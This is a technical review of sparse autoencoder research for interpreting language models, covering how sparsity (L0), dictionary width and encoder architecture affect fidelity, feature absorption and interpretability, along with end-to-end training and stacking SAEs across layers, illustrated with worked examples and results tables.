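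Research on pruning, which makes models smaller by removing weights, has gone further in choosing sparsity by layer. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) uses reconstruction error to derive a rule that removes fewer weights from early layers and progressively more from later layers. The opposite pattern in LLaDA, where deeper layers need more active latents, does not necessarily contradict this rule. Pruning changes every layer at once, so early errors affect all later layers, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how hard each layer was to reconstruct separately. The pruning rule is closer to the case where errors at layer A do the most damage.

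A fixed L0 also hides differences between tokens within a layer. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an L1 penalty on its activations. Over about a million tokens, the largest number of non-zero activations on a single token was often more than ten times the layer's average, with no consistent pattern across depth. Tokens with specific content, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", had some of the highest counts. These are the model's own activations, not SAE latents, but if SAEs behave similarly, choosing a better *k* for each layer would solve only part of the problem.

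## Choosing sparsity, width and architecture

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many latents are active on each token (L0), how many the dictionary contains (width), and how the encoder picks the active ones (architecture). Changing L0 moves an SAE along its sparsity-fidelity curve, while changing the width or architecture shifts the curve itself. SAEs with almost the same reconstruction error can differ a lot in how well their latents match recognisable concepts, so fidelity alone isn't enough to choose between them.

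### How the sparsity penalty sets L0

In a TopK SAE the designer chooses L0 directly. In a JumpReLU SAE the encoder zeroes any latent whose value *z* is not above that latent's threshold θ, and L0 depends on the penalty λ, which influences these thresholds.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues add λ to the loss for every active latent. On a single token, a tiny change in θ almost never changes which latents are active, so the loss has no useful slope. Over many tokens, however, a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few tokens where *z* was just above θ. The slope of the average loss with respect to θ is

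slope = (*I* − λ) × *p*(θ)

Here *p*(θ) is the density of *z* at the threshold, and *I* is the average increase in squared error when the latent switches off there. If *I* is less than λ, keeping the latent on at the threshold reduces the error by less than the penalty it adds, so training raises θ. The threshold stops moving when *I* equals λ.

If the latents are perpendicular, switching off a latent with value θ adds θ² to the squared error, so the threshold settles at √λ. For the vector (4, 3, 2) and λ = 5, the threshold is 2.24, which keeps the latents with values 4 and 3 and drops the one with value 2. Keeping the same two latents minimised the loss in the earlier example.

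Training has to estimate this slope from the values of *z* that fall in a window around θ. The width of the window is the bandwidth mentioned earlier. A narrow window contains few values, so the estimate is noisy, while a wide one includes values too far from θ, which bias it.

### Aiming for a particular L0

A designer who sets λ learns the resulting L0 only after training. To avoid this trial and error, both Rajamanoharan and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues have used a penalty that is smallest at a chosen target. If *n* is the number of active latents and *L* is the target, the two versions are:

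| Source | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *Jumping Ahead* | λ (*n*/*L* − 1)² |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | λ (2/*L*) (*n* − *L*)² |

The difference matters when one λ has to serve several targets. At twice the target, one more active latent costs about 2λ/*L* in the *Jumping Ahead* version, so the pressure is ten times weaker for a target of 100 than for a target of 10. In the Gemma Scope 2 version it costs about 4λ whatever the target. (The paper says the slope there should roughly match that of the ordinary penalty, which is λ, but a constant factor only changes what a given λ means.)

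A target also changes what the penalty rewards. Below the target, adding latents lowers the penalty, so training may activate latents that remove hardly any error. And if training applies the formula to each token separately, as the Gemma Scope 2 paper writes it, the average penalty depends on two things:

average of (*n* − *L*)² = (mean of *n* − *L*)² + variance of *n*

The variance term penalizes the SAE for using 50 latents on a simple token and 150 on a complicated one, even though the mean would be 100. A JumpReLU SAE trained this way would lose some of its advantage over TopK, the ability to use more latents on tokens that need them.

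### JumpReLU, Gated and TopK in 2024

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31. Every SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs had a consistently lower delta loss than the Gated SAEs. They matched the TopK SAEs and often did slightly better. The pattern was similar at all three sites.

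The improvement didn't seem to make the latents less interpretable. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs, and their ratings didn't differ much between architectures. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash model described each latent and then predicted its values from the description. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher than Gated ones on average, but scores varied far more within each architecture than between architectures.

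JumpReLU and TopK had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents, but 78 such latents would account for at least eight of those active on the average token, a large share of an L0 of 50. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that JumpReLU might lose its lead over Gated SAEs if these latents were removed. McDougall and colleagues later eliminated them from Gemma Scope 2 with an extra penalty on frequently active latents, but do not report how much this reduced fidelity.

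### A more recent comparison

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained several SAE architectures on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With about 16,000 latents, an L0 of about 80 and 500 million training tokens, BatchTopK and JumpReLU both recovered 98.7% of the loss. An ordinary ReLU SAE recovered 96.4%.

Both scores look high because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage. Since the site is the same, the unrecovered loss is easier to compare. It was 1.3% for BatchTopK and JumpReLU and 3.6% for ReLU, so the ReLU SAE raised the loss nearly three times as much. Replacing it with designs that use a threshold or a cutoff improved fidelity, but the newer designs differ little from one another, at least at this site.

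### Width and its diminishing returns

Gemma Scope includes a series of SAEs that doubles in width from 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁹ latents (about 16,000 to 524,000), so researchers can follow what happens to a latent as the dictionary grows. Wider SAEs generally reconstruct better at a given L0, but the gain from each doubling is modest.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this to TopK SAEs on GPT-4. With *n* latents, of which *k* are active, the normalised squared error is approximately

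error = exp(α + β_k ln *k* + β_n ln *n* + γ ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(ζ + η ln *k*)

The Greek letters are fitted constants. The formula is easier to read at a fixed *k*, where it becomes

error = *A* × *n*^(β_n + γ ln *k*) + *B*

The first part shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active because the fitted γ is negative. *B* doesn't depend on width, so it is a floor that only a higher *k* can lower. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error stayed roughly constant with width in the middle layers of Gemma 2, which is consistent with such a floor, although the two may have different causes.

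Increasing width reduces error slowly. For example, suppose the exponent is −0.15, the floor *B* is 0.20, and an SAE with 2¹⁴ latents has an error of 0.35, which is 0.15 above the floor. Making the dictionary 32 times larger, with 2¹⁹ latents, multiplies the part above the floor by 32^−0.15, or about 0.59. The total error falls only to about 0.29, which is more than four-fifths of the original error.

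### Splitting and absorption

Extra width also changes what the latents represent. McDougall and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a high-level feature in a small SAE breaks into several finer ones in a wider SAE. A latent for animals might split into latents for dogs, birds and fish. The finer latents can be useful, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model is representing an animal must now find and combine several of them.

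Absorption is a worse problem, because the general latent remains but no longer fires everywhere it should. Suppose that 100 tokens refer to animals and 20 of those refer to dogs. The model represents an animal with the direction **a**, and adds a further direction **d** for dogs. Two dictionaries can reconstruct all 100 tokens perfectly:

| Dictionary | Animal latent fires on | Dog latent points along | Dog latent fires on | Total activations |
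|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 100 tokens | **d** | 20 tokens | 120 |
| Absorbed feature | 80 tokens | **a** + **d** | 20 tokens | 100 |

The dictionary with the absorbed feature uses fewer latents with no more error, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Its animal latent looks convincing from the texts that activate it, but it never activates on dogs, so a researcher who used it as a detector would miss a fifth of the animals.

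Ghosh and colleagues' results show how absorption varies with width and L0. The next table gives the average absorption score for SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, where lower is better:

| Architecture | L0 about 80, 16k latents | L0 about 80, 65k latents | L0 about 160, 16k latents | L0 about 160, 65k latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 9.3% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| JumpReLU | 13.5% | 27.1% | 4.8% | 12.8% |
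| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, quadrupling the width at least doubled absorption, while doubling L0 cut it by at least half. Both effects fit the example, since a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents that can absorb a general one, and a higher L0 leaves room to activate the general and the specific latent together. At an L0 of 80, the wider SAEs had more absorption but less unrecovered loss (1.0% rather than 1.3%). At an L0 of 160, the extra width made no measurable difference to loss recovered.

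A Matryoshka SAE largely avoids the problem. It divides the latents into nested sets and trains each set to reconstruct the activation using only the latents in that set. In Ghosh and colleagues' narrower SAEs, the smallest set has 512 latents. If that set has a latent for animals but none for dogs, the animal latent has to fire on dogs too, or the set will reconstruct the activation less accurately. Absorption was about 2% or less in all four Matryoshka SAEs, and they recovered at most slightly less of the loss than BatchTopK SAEs.

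### Does better fidelity give better features?

SAEBench compares SAEs on more than reconstruction scores. Its eight evaluations include automated interpretability, absorption, and sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents. Others test whether changing selected latents has the intended effect on the model without side effects. Its main finding was that better sparsity and fidelity scores didn't reliably lead to better results on the other evaluations. Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse fidelity than other architectures but were better at separating concepts.

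Ghosh and colleagues used the same evaluations, and their narrower SAEs show the same mismatch:

| Architecture | L0 | Unrecovered loss | Absorption | Automated interpretability | Probing accuracy, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.0 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 0.849 | 0.806 |
| JumpReLU | 83.0 | 1.3% | 13.5% | 0.822 | 0.748 |
| BatchTopK | 80.2 | 1.3% | 9.3% | 0.821 | 0.765 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 80.1 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.849 | 0.806 |

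The ReLU SAE has by far the worst fidelity and the most absorption, yet it ties with Matryoshka for the best interpretability and probing scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK would be the best choices based on fidelity alone, but Matryoshka is best or tied for best on the other three measures.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. Between 25 and 500 million training tokens, the probing accuracy of the BatchTopK SAE fell from 0.787 to 0.729, then rose to 0.765. The gaps in absorption and in unrecovered loss are larger and easier to trust.

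*Size Doesn't Matter* has a cleaner test, because it changes only how the encoder scores each latent. An ordinary encoder computes an inner product between the activation and the latent's encoder direction, so the score grows with the activation's length as well as its alignment. The paper replaces this with

score = e^*b* × ‖**x**‖^*a* × cos(**x**, **w**) + bias

where **w** is the latent's encoder direction and *a* and *b* are learned. With *a* = 1 this is an ordinary inner product up to a scale factor, and with *a* = 0 the activation's length has no effect. The argument for the change is that RMSNorm removes the length before the next attention layer or MLP reads the residual stream, so a latent that detects length detects something the model mostly ignores.

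For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and 80 active per token, the averages over three training runs were:

| Encoder | FVE | Probing accuracy, one latent | Learned *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.770 | 0.667 | – |
| Cosine, one *a* for all latents | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.26 |
| Cosine, separate *a* for each latent | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.08 on average |

The cosine SAE scored 14 points higher than the ordinary SAE in probing, with almost no change in FVE. Their splicing scores agreed to within about 0.002. Most of the probing gain came from concepts that the ordinary SAE had no good latent for. *Size Doesn't Matter* found 8,661 pairs of latents, one from each dictionary, that had similar directions and fired on the same tokens. When probing used only these latents, the cosine SAE's advantage shrank to two points. The ordinary SAE's unpaired latents had 86% of their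 activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

The claim of matched reconstruction may not hold across all tokens, though. On that same quarter of tokens, the paper reports that the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations, with an FVE of −184. Errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would push the overall FVE far below zero, so the overall figure of 0.770 must come from different tokens or a different calculation. If it excludes the worst tokens, the two encoders match on ordinary tokens, but the cosine encoder is much better on long activations.

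The advantage was also smaller on Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 points, and it disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, a different normalisation. The ordinary encoder was better at detecting sentiment in Qwen3-8B. Human-readable descriptions were about equally successful for all three encoders, so a researcher who judged these SAEs only by FVE and automated interpretability would have missed the difference.

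*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports good scores for SAEs with frozen random decoders, which also suggests that good fidelity is weak evidence of what the latents mean. Poor fidelity is still a good reason to reject an SAE, since its latents leave out too much.

### How much training data the features need

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap when they varied the amount of training data. One ReLU SAE for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. However, its L0 also rose from 502 to 788, which should have improved reconstruction by itself. The comparison is fairer for Gemma 2 2B, because its BatchTopK SAEs had almost the same L0 throughout. For those with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, loss recovered rose from 97.9% to 98.7%, which cut the unrecovered loss by more than a third.

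To find out whether the latents were the same, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a small-data SAE with one in the 500-million-token SAE. They matched the encoder directions and decoder directions separately, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total cosine similarity. A latent has a counterpart if both matchings pick the same partner. It counts as shared only if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

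| Training tokens | BatchTopK, counterpart | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, counterpart | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The stricter criterion is the relevant one for studying individual latents. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the SAE trained on less data responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. At 50 million tokens, most latents in both architectures still had no close match in the reference SAE, even though fidelity was nearly the same.

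Part of this mismatch may be unrelated to the data. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learned substantially different latents. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. Their runs therefore probably shared a starting point, and runs from different starting points might match even less well. It's also unclear whether the small-data SAEs received fewer updates. Ghosh and colleagues say that they fixed the number of training steps but also that they used each activation once in batches of 2,048, which would give about 2,400 steps for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million.

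### L0 and automated interpretability

There is little reason to prefer sparse SAEs to moderately dense ones unless a higher L0 lowers interpretability, and results on this differ. McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved the fidelity of residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B without much effect on automated interpretability scores. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B, interpretability fell as L0 rose. For ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, it dropped from 0.849 at an L0 of 84 to 0.712 at an L0 of 1,290. For JumpReLU SAEs, it fell from 0.822 to 0.775 when L0 doubled from 83 to 167.

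Differences in how often the latents fire may explain much of this. On average, a latent fires on a fraction L0/width of tokens, which is 7.9% in the densest of these ReLU SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, even an L0 of 150 with 16,000 latents gives only 0.9%, and the extra penalty removes latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that latents that fire more often are slightly less interpretable. They also used Matryoshka training, and in Ghosh and colleagues' wider Matryoshka SAEs the score hardly changed, from 0.820 at an L0 of 80 to 0.817 at 160.

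Differences in L0 can also distort comparisons of other choices, such as training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and these were more interpretable than SAEs trained on a random sample in 79% of comparisons. But for the narrower BatchTopK SAE at 50 million tokens, this choice also lowered L0 on the evaluation text from 79.7 to 57.6. The SAEs had trained on activations with unusually large norms, so fewer latents passed the threshold on ordinary ones. The lower L0 may explain some of the gain in interpretability.

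### Can an L0 be wrong?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE's L0 can be wrong, rather than just a different compromise between sparsity and fidelity. In their view, an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features because this improves its reconstruction, and one with too high an L0 finds other solutions that also mix features. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

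A small example shows why reconstruction can reward the wrong latents. Suppose a model has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three kinds of activation are equally common: one with only feature A, one with only feature B, and one with both. An SAE has two latents but may use only one per token. It could learn the true directions, or it could tilt latent A towards feature B, to about (0.85, 0.53):

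| Activation | Squared error, true directions | Squared error, latent A tilted |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), only A | 0 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1), only B | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), both | 1 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1 | 0.38 |

Tilting the latent removes 62% of the error, so training will produce the dictionary in which latent A partly represents feature B. This dictionary also looks much better than the true one on a sparsity-fidelity plot. If the SAE could use two latents, the true directions would give zero error, but the tilted ones would not, because reconstructing (1, 0) would require subtracting some of latent B, and latent activations can't be negative.

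An SAE with more latents than it needs can represent one direction with two latents, both tilted away from it. Delisle and Tan found something similar along the first principal component.

The argument depends on there being a correct set of features to recover. The toy example was built with one, but a language model may represent concepts at several levels of detail, such as dogs, animals and living things, in which case SAEs with different widths and L0s might each give a reasonable description. Also, no single *k* suits every token, although BatchTopK and JumpReLU can partly adapt to this.

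Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs provide a partial test. If an L0 of 80 is too low for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, doubling it should make the latents better on measures other than fidelity. With 16,000 latents, the results were mixed:

| Measure | BatchTopK, L0 80 | BatchTopK, L0 160 | JumpReLU, L0 83 | JumpReLU, L0 167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 9.3% | 2.5% | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others | 0.573 | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.604 |
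| Automated interpretability | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.765 | 0.704 | 0.748 | 0.729 |

The improvements in absorption and targeted changes support Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but the declines in interpretability and probing don't, though the probing scores are noisy. 160 may be closer to the right value, with the two declining measures favouring sparse latents for other reasons, but there isn't enough evidence here to tell.

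Another objection, based on the cosine encoder, is that L0 may not be the main cause of bad latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* also compared the encoders with *k* set to 10 and 160, and the cosine encoder was still 8 to 11 points better at probing. An SAE with a sensible L0 can evidently still fill its dictionary with latents that respond to the wrong thing.

Learning the same latents in repeated runs wouldn't show that they are correct either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary. In the toy example with one active latent, that best dictionary is the tilted one, so every successful run would learn the same incorrect latents.

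### Ways to choose an L0

One approach is to set the number of active latents for each token from its latent scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, do this with sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the amount so that the remaining values add up to one. For the scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.3), it subtracts 0.55 and leaves two latents active, with values 0.65 and 0.35. A token with one dominant score gets a single active latent.

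On a set of images, this SAE used 24 latents per image on average. Wang and colleagues then retrained BatchTopK with *k* = 24 instead of 32. This raised its accuracy at recognising types of food from 37.9% to 44.5% when they kept only the five most relevant latents for each class. Results for TopK were mixed, and with only one latent per class its accuracy fell from 8.6% to 1.0%. They did not test the method for choosing *k* on text.

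More fundamentally, the count also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores in the example by four leaves only one latent active. Training sets that scale by minimising reconstruction error, the same objective that favoured the tilted latent, so the automatically chosen count is not necessarily the number of features in the activation.

No measurement available today identifies a correct L0 for a real language model, so the choice has to depend on what the SAE is for. A reasonable procedure is:

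1. Train SAEs with the same width and architecture at several values of L0, such as 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, or take them from a release. Gemma Scope 2 has target L0s of 10, 50 and 150 at four layers of each model.
2. Rule out those whose KL divergence or delta loss is too high for the intended use.
3. Test the others on concepts with known labels that matter to the project. Absorption and single-latent probing are useful here because they can get worse while fidelity improves.
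4. Check how much the decoder directions overlap. In the toy example, the cosine between the two latents rises from 0 to 0.53 when latent A tilts, and a researcher can measure this without knowing the true features. Related concepts can overlap for good reasons, so a sharp rise between neighbouring values of L0 is more informative than the overlap itself.
5. Look for the latents that the project relies on in SAEs with a neighbouring L0 and in another training run. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at these layers.

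The last three steps will sometimes lead to different choices, and the decision should then depend on which kind of mistake matters more. Of the two JumpReLU SAEs in the table above, the one with an L0 of 167 is the better choice for someone who wants a latent to detect every mention of a concept, because absorption would make the sparser SAE miss more cases. Someone who has to read and label thousands of latents may do better with the one with an L0 of 83, since its latents are easier to describe. If absorption is the main reason for wanting a higher L0, switching to a Matryoshka SAE would probably help more than doubling L0. At an L0 of 80, the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption than either of the others had at 160, and it kept its higher interpretability score.

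## Training against the model's output and replacing several sites at once

Ordinary SAE training minimises the squared error at one site, and any improvement in delta loss is a by-product. End-to-end training instead runs the rest of the model on the reconstruction and penalises changes in the predictions, which lowers the delta loss of a single SAE. But circuit analysis needs SAEs at many sites, and the delta loss from using them all at once can be very different from the sum of their separate delta losses.

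### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with the loss

L = KL(spliced predictions, clean predictions) + λ‖**f**(**x**)‖₁

The loss does not include the squared error between **x** and **x̂**. The language model's weights stay fixed, and gradients flow back through its later layers to the SAE.

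The risk is that the later layers reach the right predictions through different computations from the original model's. For example, an SAE could write along a direction that the model normally uses for something else, because a later layer happens to turn it into the right output. Braun and colleagues therefore also tested a version with an extra loss term that penalizes the squared error in the activations of the layers after the SAE.

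The next table compares SAEs with similar delta losses at the input to layer 6. Each started with 46,080 latents and trained on about 410 million tokens. A latent counts as live if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens. The last column is the average length of the reconstruction divided by that of the activation, excluding the first token.

| Training loss, besides the L1 penalty | L0 | Live latents | Delta loss | Relative length |
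|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the SAE's own site | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| KL divergence and squared error in later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 40% as many active latents as the ordinary one. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's delta loss. Giving the ordinary SAEs more latents or twice the training data did not noticeably close the gap.

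But the end-to-end reconstructions were less than a third as long as the activations. GPT-2 normalises the stream before each layer uses it, so a shortened stream can still produce good predictions. However, what later layers add becomes larger relative to the stream. If a stream of length 10 shrinks to 3.1, an MLP output of length 1 goes from a tenth of the stream's length to about a third. Activations in the later layers were also much further from their clean values than with the ordinary SAE, and two end-to-end runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. The extra term largely fixed both problems but raised L0 somewhat.

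The first principal component at layer 10 shows where an SAE can use fewer latents. Its direction nearly coincides with that of the massive activation on the first token. When Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction on other tokens with its value from unrelated text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the next 29 components. The ordinary SAE still reproduced the component faithfully, and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction. The SAE with the extra term had two latents in that cluster and reproduced the component poorly, with a correlation of 0.26 on tokens after the first.

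At similar L0, SAEs trained with the extra term scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability, and at similar delta loss they scored higher at two of three layers. They took two to three and a half times as long to train.

These experiments covered only two small models and used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, a weak baseline by current standards. The gain may be smaller for newer SAE designs.

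### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, obtained most of the benefit of end-to-end training by adding KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million training tokens. This reduced delta loss by 20% to 50%.

Full end-to-end training takes more computation partly because it rules out several shortcuts. Karvonen gives the example of six SAEs at a model's middle layer. Ordinary training can stop each forward pass halfway through the model, and all six SAEs can share the resulting activations. End-to-end training has to run the whole model separately for each SAE, and it replaces the single forward pass with two forward passes and a backward pass, which counts as two more. The language model therefore does up to 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 times as much computation. Total training time rises by less because training the SAE itself also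 takes time.

The main comparison used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B for 500 million tokens in total. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the short fine-tune matched or outperformed full end-to-end training in about half the time. With 20, the fine-tune did worse than full end-to-end training and had not converged. With 160, even ordinary training without a fine-tune was about as good as full end-to-end training, whereas the gap between them in GPT-2 small was large. All runs used the same data order, without the shuffling that normally helps ordinary training.

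The errors that fine-tuning removes seem to have a simple structure. Rank-two updates to each SAE weight matrix, which have a tiny fraction of the free parameters, still produced more than half of the gain from unrestricted fine-tuning. A small linear correction after the SAE produced about 60% of it. Adding such a correction to a fine-tuned SAE hardly helped, so the two methods probably fix the same errors. Researchers can also adapt the language model's weights to the SAE, but that did slightly worse and changes the model they are trying to explain.

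Lower delta loss did not reliably produce better latents. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved at single-latent probing and at changing one attribute without affecting others, but got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs with full end-to-end training scored notably worse on several of these tests, including absorption, despite similar delta losses. Karvonen suspects that unshuffled data caused this, because it puts many related tokens from the same text in each training batch. But increasing the batch from 2 to 32 sequences made little difference when fine-tuning, which is some evidence against this explanation.

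### Balancing the two losses

Squared error and KL divergence have very different scales. Karvonen found ratios between 50 and 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. A fixed weight for the KL term would need retuning each time. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues fine-tune a few of their SAEs and transcoders with

L = (MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE / KL

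Training recalculates α for each batch but treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The designer chooses β, and β = 1 gives Karvonen's loss. (Both papers add a tiny number to the denominator of α to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose the MSE is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.004, so α is 50. With β = 1, the loss is (0.2 + 50 × 0.004)/2 = 0.2, the same as the MSE. Any other β would give the same value, because α · KL always equals the MSE. Since the scale of the loss doesn't change, a sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training keeps roughly the same weight relative to it.

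This is also why training has to treat α as a constant. If it differentiated through α, the KL divergence would cancel out, leaving ordinary MSE training.

With α fixed at 50, consider a small change to the SAE that raises the MSE by 1%, to 0.202, and lowers the KL divergence by 3%, to 0.00388:

| β | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | (0.202 + 0.194)/2 = 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | (0.202 + 0.0485)/1.25 = 0.2004 |

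The change lowers the loss at β = 1 but raises it at β = 0.25. In effect, a 1% reduction in the KL divergence offsets a β% increase in the MSE.

McDougall and colleagues do not report how much fine-tuning improved their SAEs, so Karvonen's results are the better guide to what it achieves.

### How errors combine across layers

Everything so far concerns one SAE at a time. When several SAEs run in the same forward pass, the model computes the second SAE's input from the first one's reconstruction, so that input may differ from anything in the second SAE's training data.

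Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream passes through one SAE, then a block that adds a fixed vector, then a second SAE. For simplicity, assume each unit of squared error in the final stream raises the loss by 1. The table shows two cases. In the first, neither SAE has a latent for the second coordinate. In the other, the later SAE has one that fires only above a threshold of 2.

| | Missing latents | Threshold of 2 |
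|---|---|---|
| Clean stream at the first site | (3, 1) | (3, 1.2) |
| First SAE's reconstruction | (3, 0) | (3, 0.9) |
| Vector added by the block | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Clean stream at the second site | (4, 1) | (4, 2.2) |
| Final stream with only the first SAE | (4, 0) | (4, 1.9) |
| Final stream with only the second SAE | (4, 0) | (4, 2.2) |
| Final stream with both | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Sum of the separate delta losses | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 |
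| Delta loss with both | 1 | 4.84 |

With the missing latents, the joint damage is only half the sum of the separate damages, because the second SAE cannot remove content that the first has removed. With the threshold, two SAEs that look almost perfect separately do serious damage together, because the first SAE's small error lowers the second coordinate from 2.2 to 1.9 and the second SAE then drops it.

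*ReSAE* defines "overinteraction" as the joint delta loss minus the sum of the separate delta losses. It is −1 in the first case and +4.75 in the second. A negative value means that replacing the sites together does less damage than the sum suggests, but single-site tests are still an inaccurate guide to the total.

### Training on what earlier layers don't predict

*ReSAE* proposes SAEs for use at several layers of the residual stream together. Much of the stream at a later layer is left over from earlier ones, so ordinary SAEs at both layers spend latents on the same content. A ReSAE trains only on the part of the later activation that a linear map plus an offset cannot predict from the earlier one. If **h**₁ and **h**₂ are the activations at the two layers, its target is

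**r** = **h**₂ − (A**h**₁ + **c**)

The matrix A and the offset **c** come from a regression on 500,000 tokens, before SAE training starts. To reconstruct the full activation, the method applies the same map to the earlier reconstruction and adds the new SAE's output:

**ĥ**₂ = A**ĥ**₁ + **c** + **r̂**

When both SAEs run in one forward pass, the method also subtracts A**ĥ**₁ + **c** from the activation that arrives at the second site. An error that spreads from the first layer as the map predicts therefore never reaches the second SAE's input. In the threshold example, the map would add (1, 1). The second SAE's input would be (4, 1.9) − (4, 1.9) = (0, 0), and if its output were zero too, the final stream would be (4, 1.9). The joint delta loss would be 0.09 instead of 4.84. In a real model, the block's contribution varies from token to token, so the second SAE still has something to reconstruct.

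For Pythia-1.4B, the experiments used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with BatchTopK SAEs of 65,536 latents trained on 500 million tokens, and average L0s of 40, 80, 160 and 320. Some of the results:

| Measure | L0 | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the full activation | 40 to 320 | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Average cosine of a latent with its nearest neighbour | 80 | 0.222 | 0.189 |
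| Probing accuracy, five latents | 40 | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, ablating in all four layers | 160 | −0.013 | −0.124 |

ReSAEs explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every L0. They explained even less of the variance in the residual target itself, between 0.696 and 0.832, which suggests that the map had removed the easier part. Their latents overlapped less and were better for probing, but this probing advantage almost disappeared at an L0 of 320. Ordinary SAEs were usually better for removing spurious correlations.

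The effect on the model's predictions depends on which inputs the SAEs receive. In one test, every SAE received the clean activation for its layer, and ReSAEs had the lowest cross-entropy at every L0. At an L0 of 320, their cross-entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model, a delta loss of 0.138. This test doesn't measure how errors accumulate. For ordinary SAEs, the result depends only on layer 18, because writing a reconstruction of the clean stream there erases the effects of all earlier replacements.

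In the more realistic test, each SAE received the activations produced by the earlier replacements. Ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest L0s, and ReSAEs did better only at L0s of 160 and 320. So the claim that ReSAEs recover more loss while explaining less variance holds for Pythia-1.4B only with clean inputs or a fairly high L0.

Ordinary SAEs had strongly negative overinteraction in this test, especially at low L0, as in the missing-latents example. Predictions that are already bad also have less room to get worse. At an L0 of 80 and above, the overinteraction of ReSAEs was much closer to zero, so their joint damage is easier to predict from single-layer tests, but at 80 that damage was still no smaller than with ordinary SAEs.

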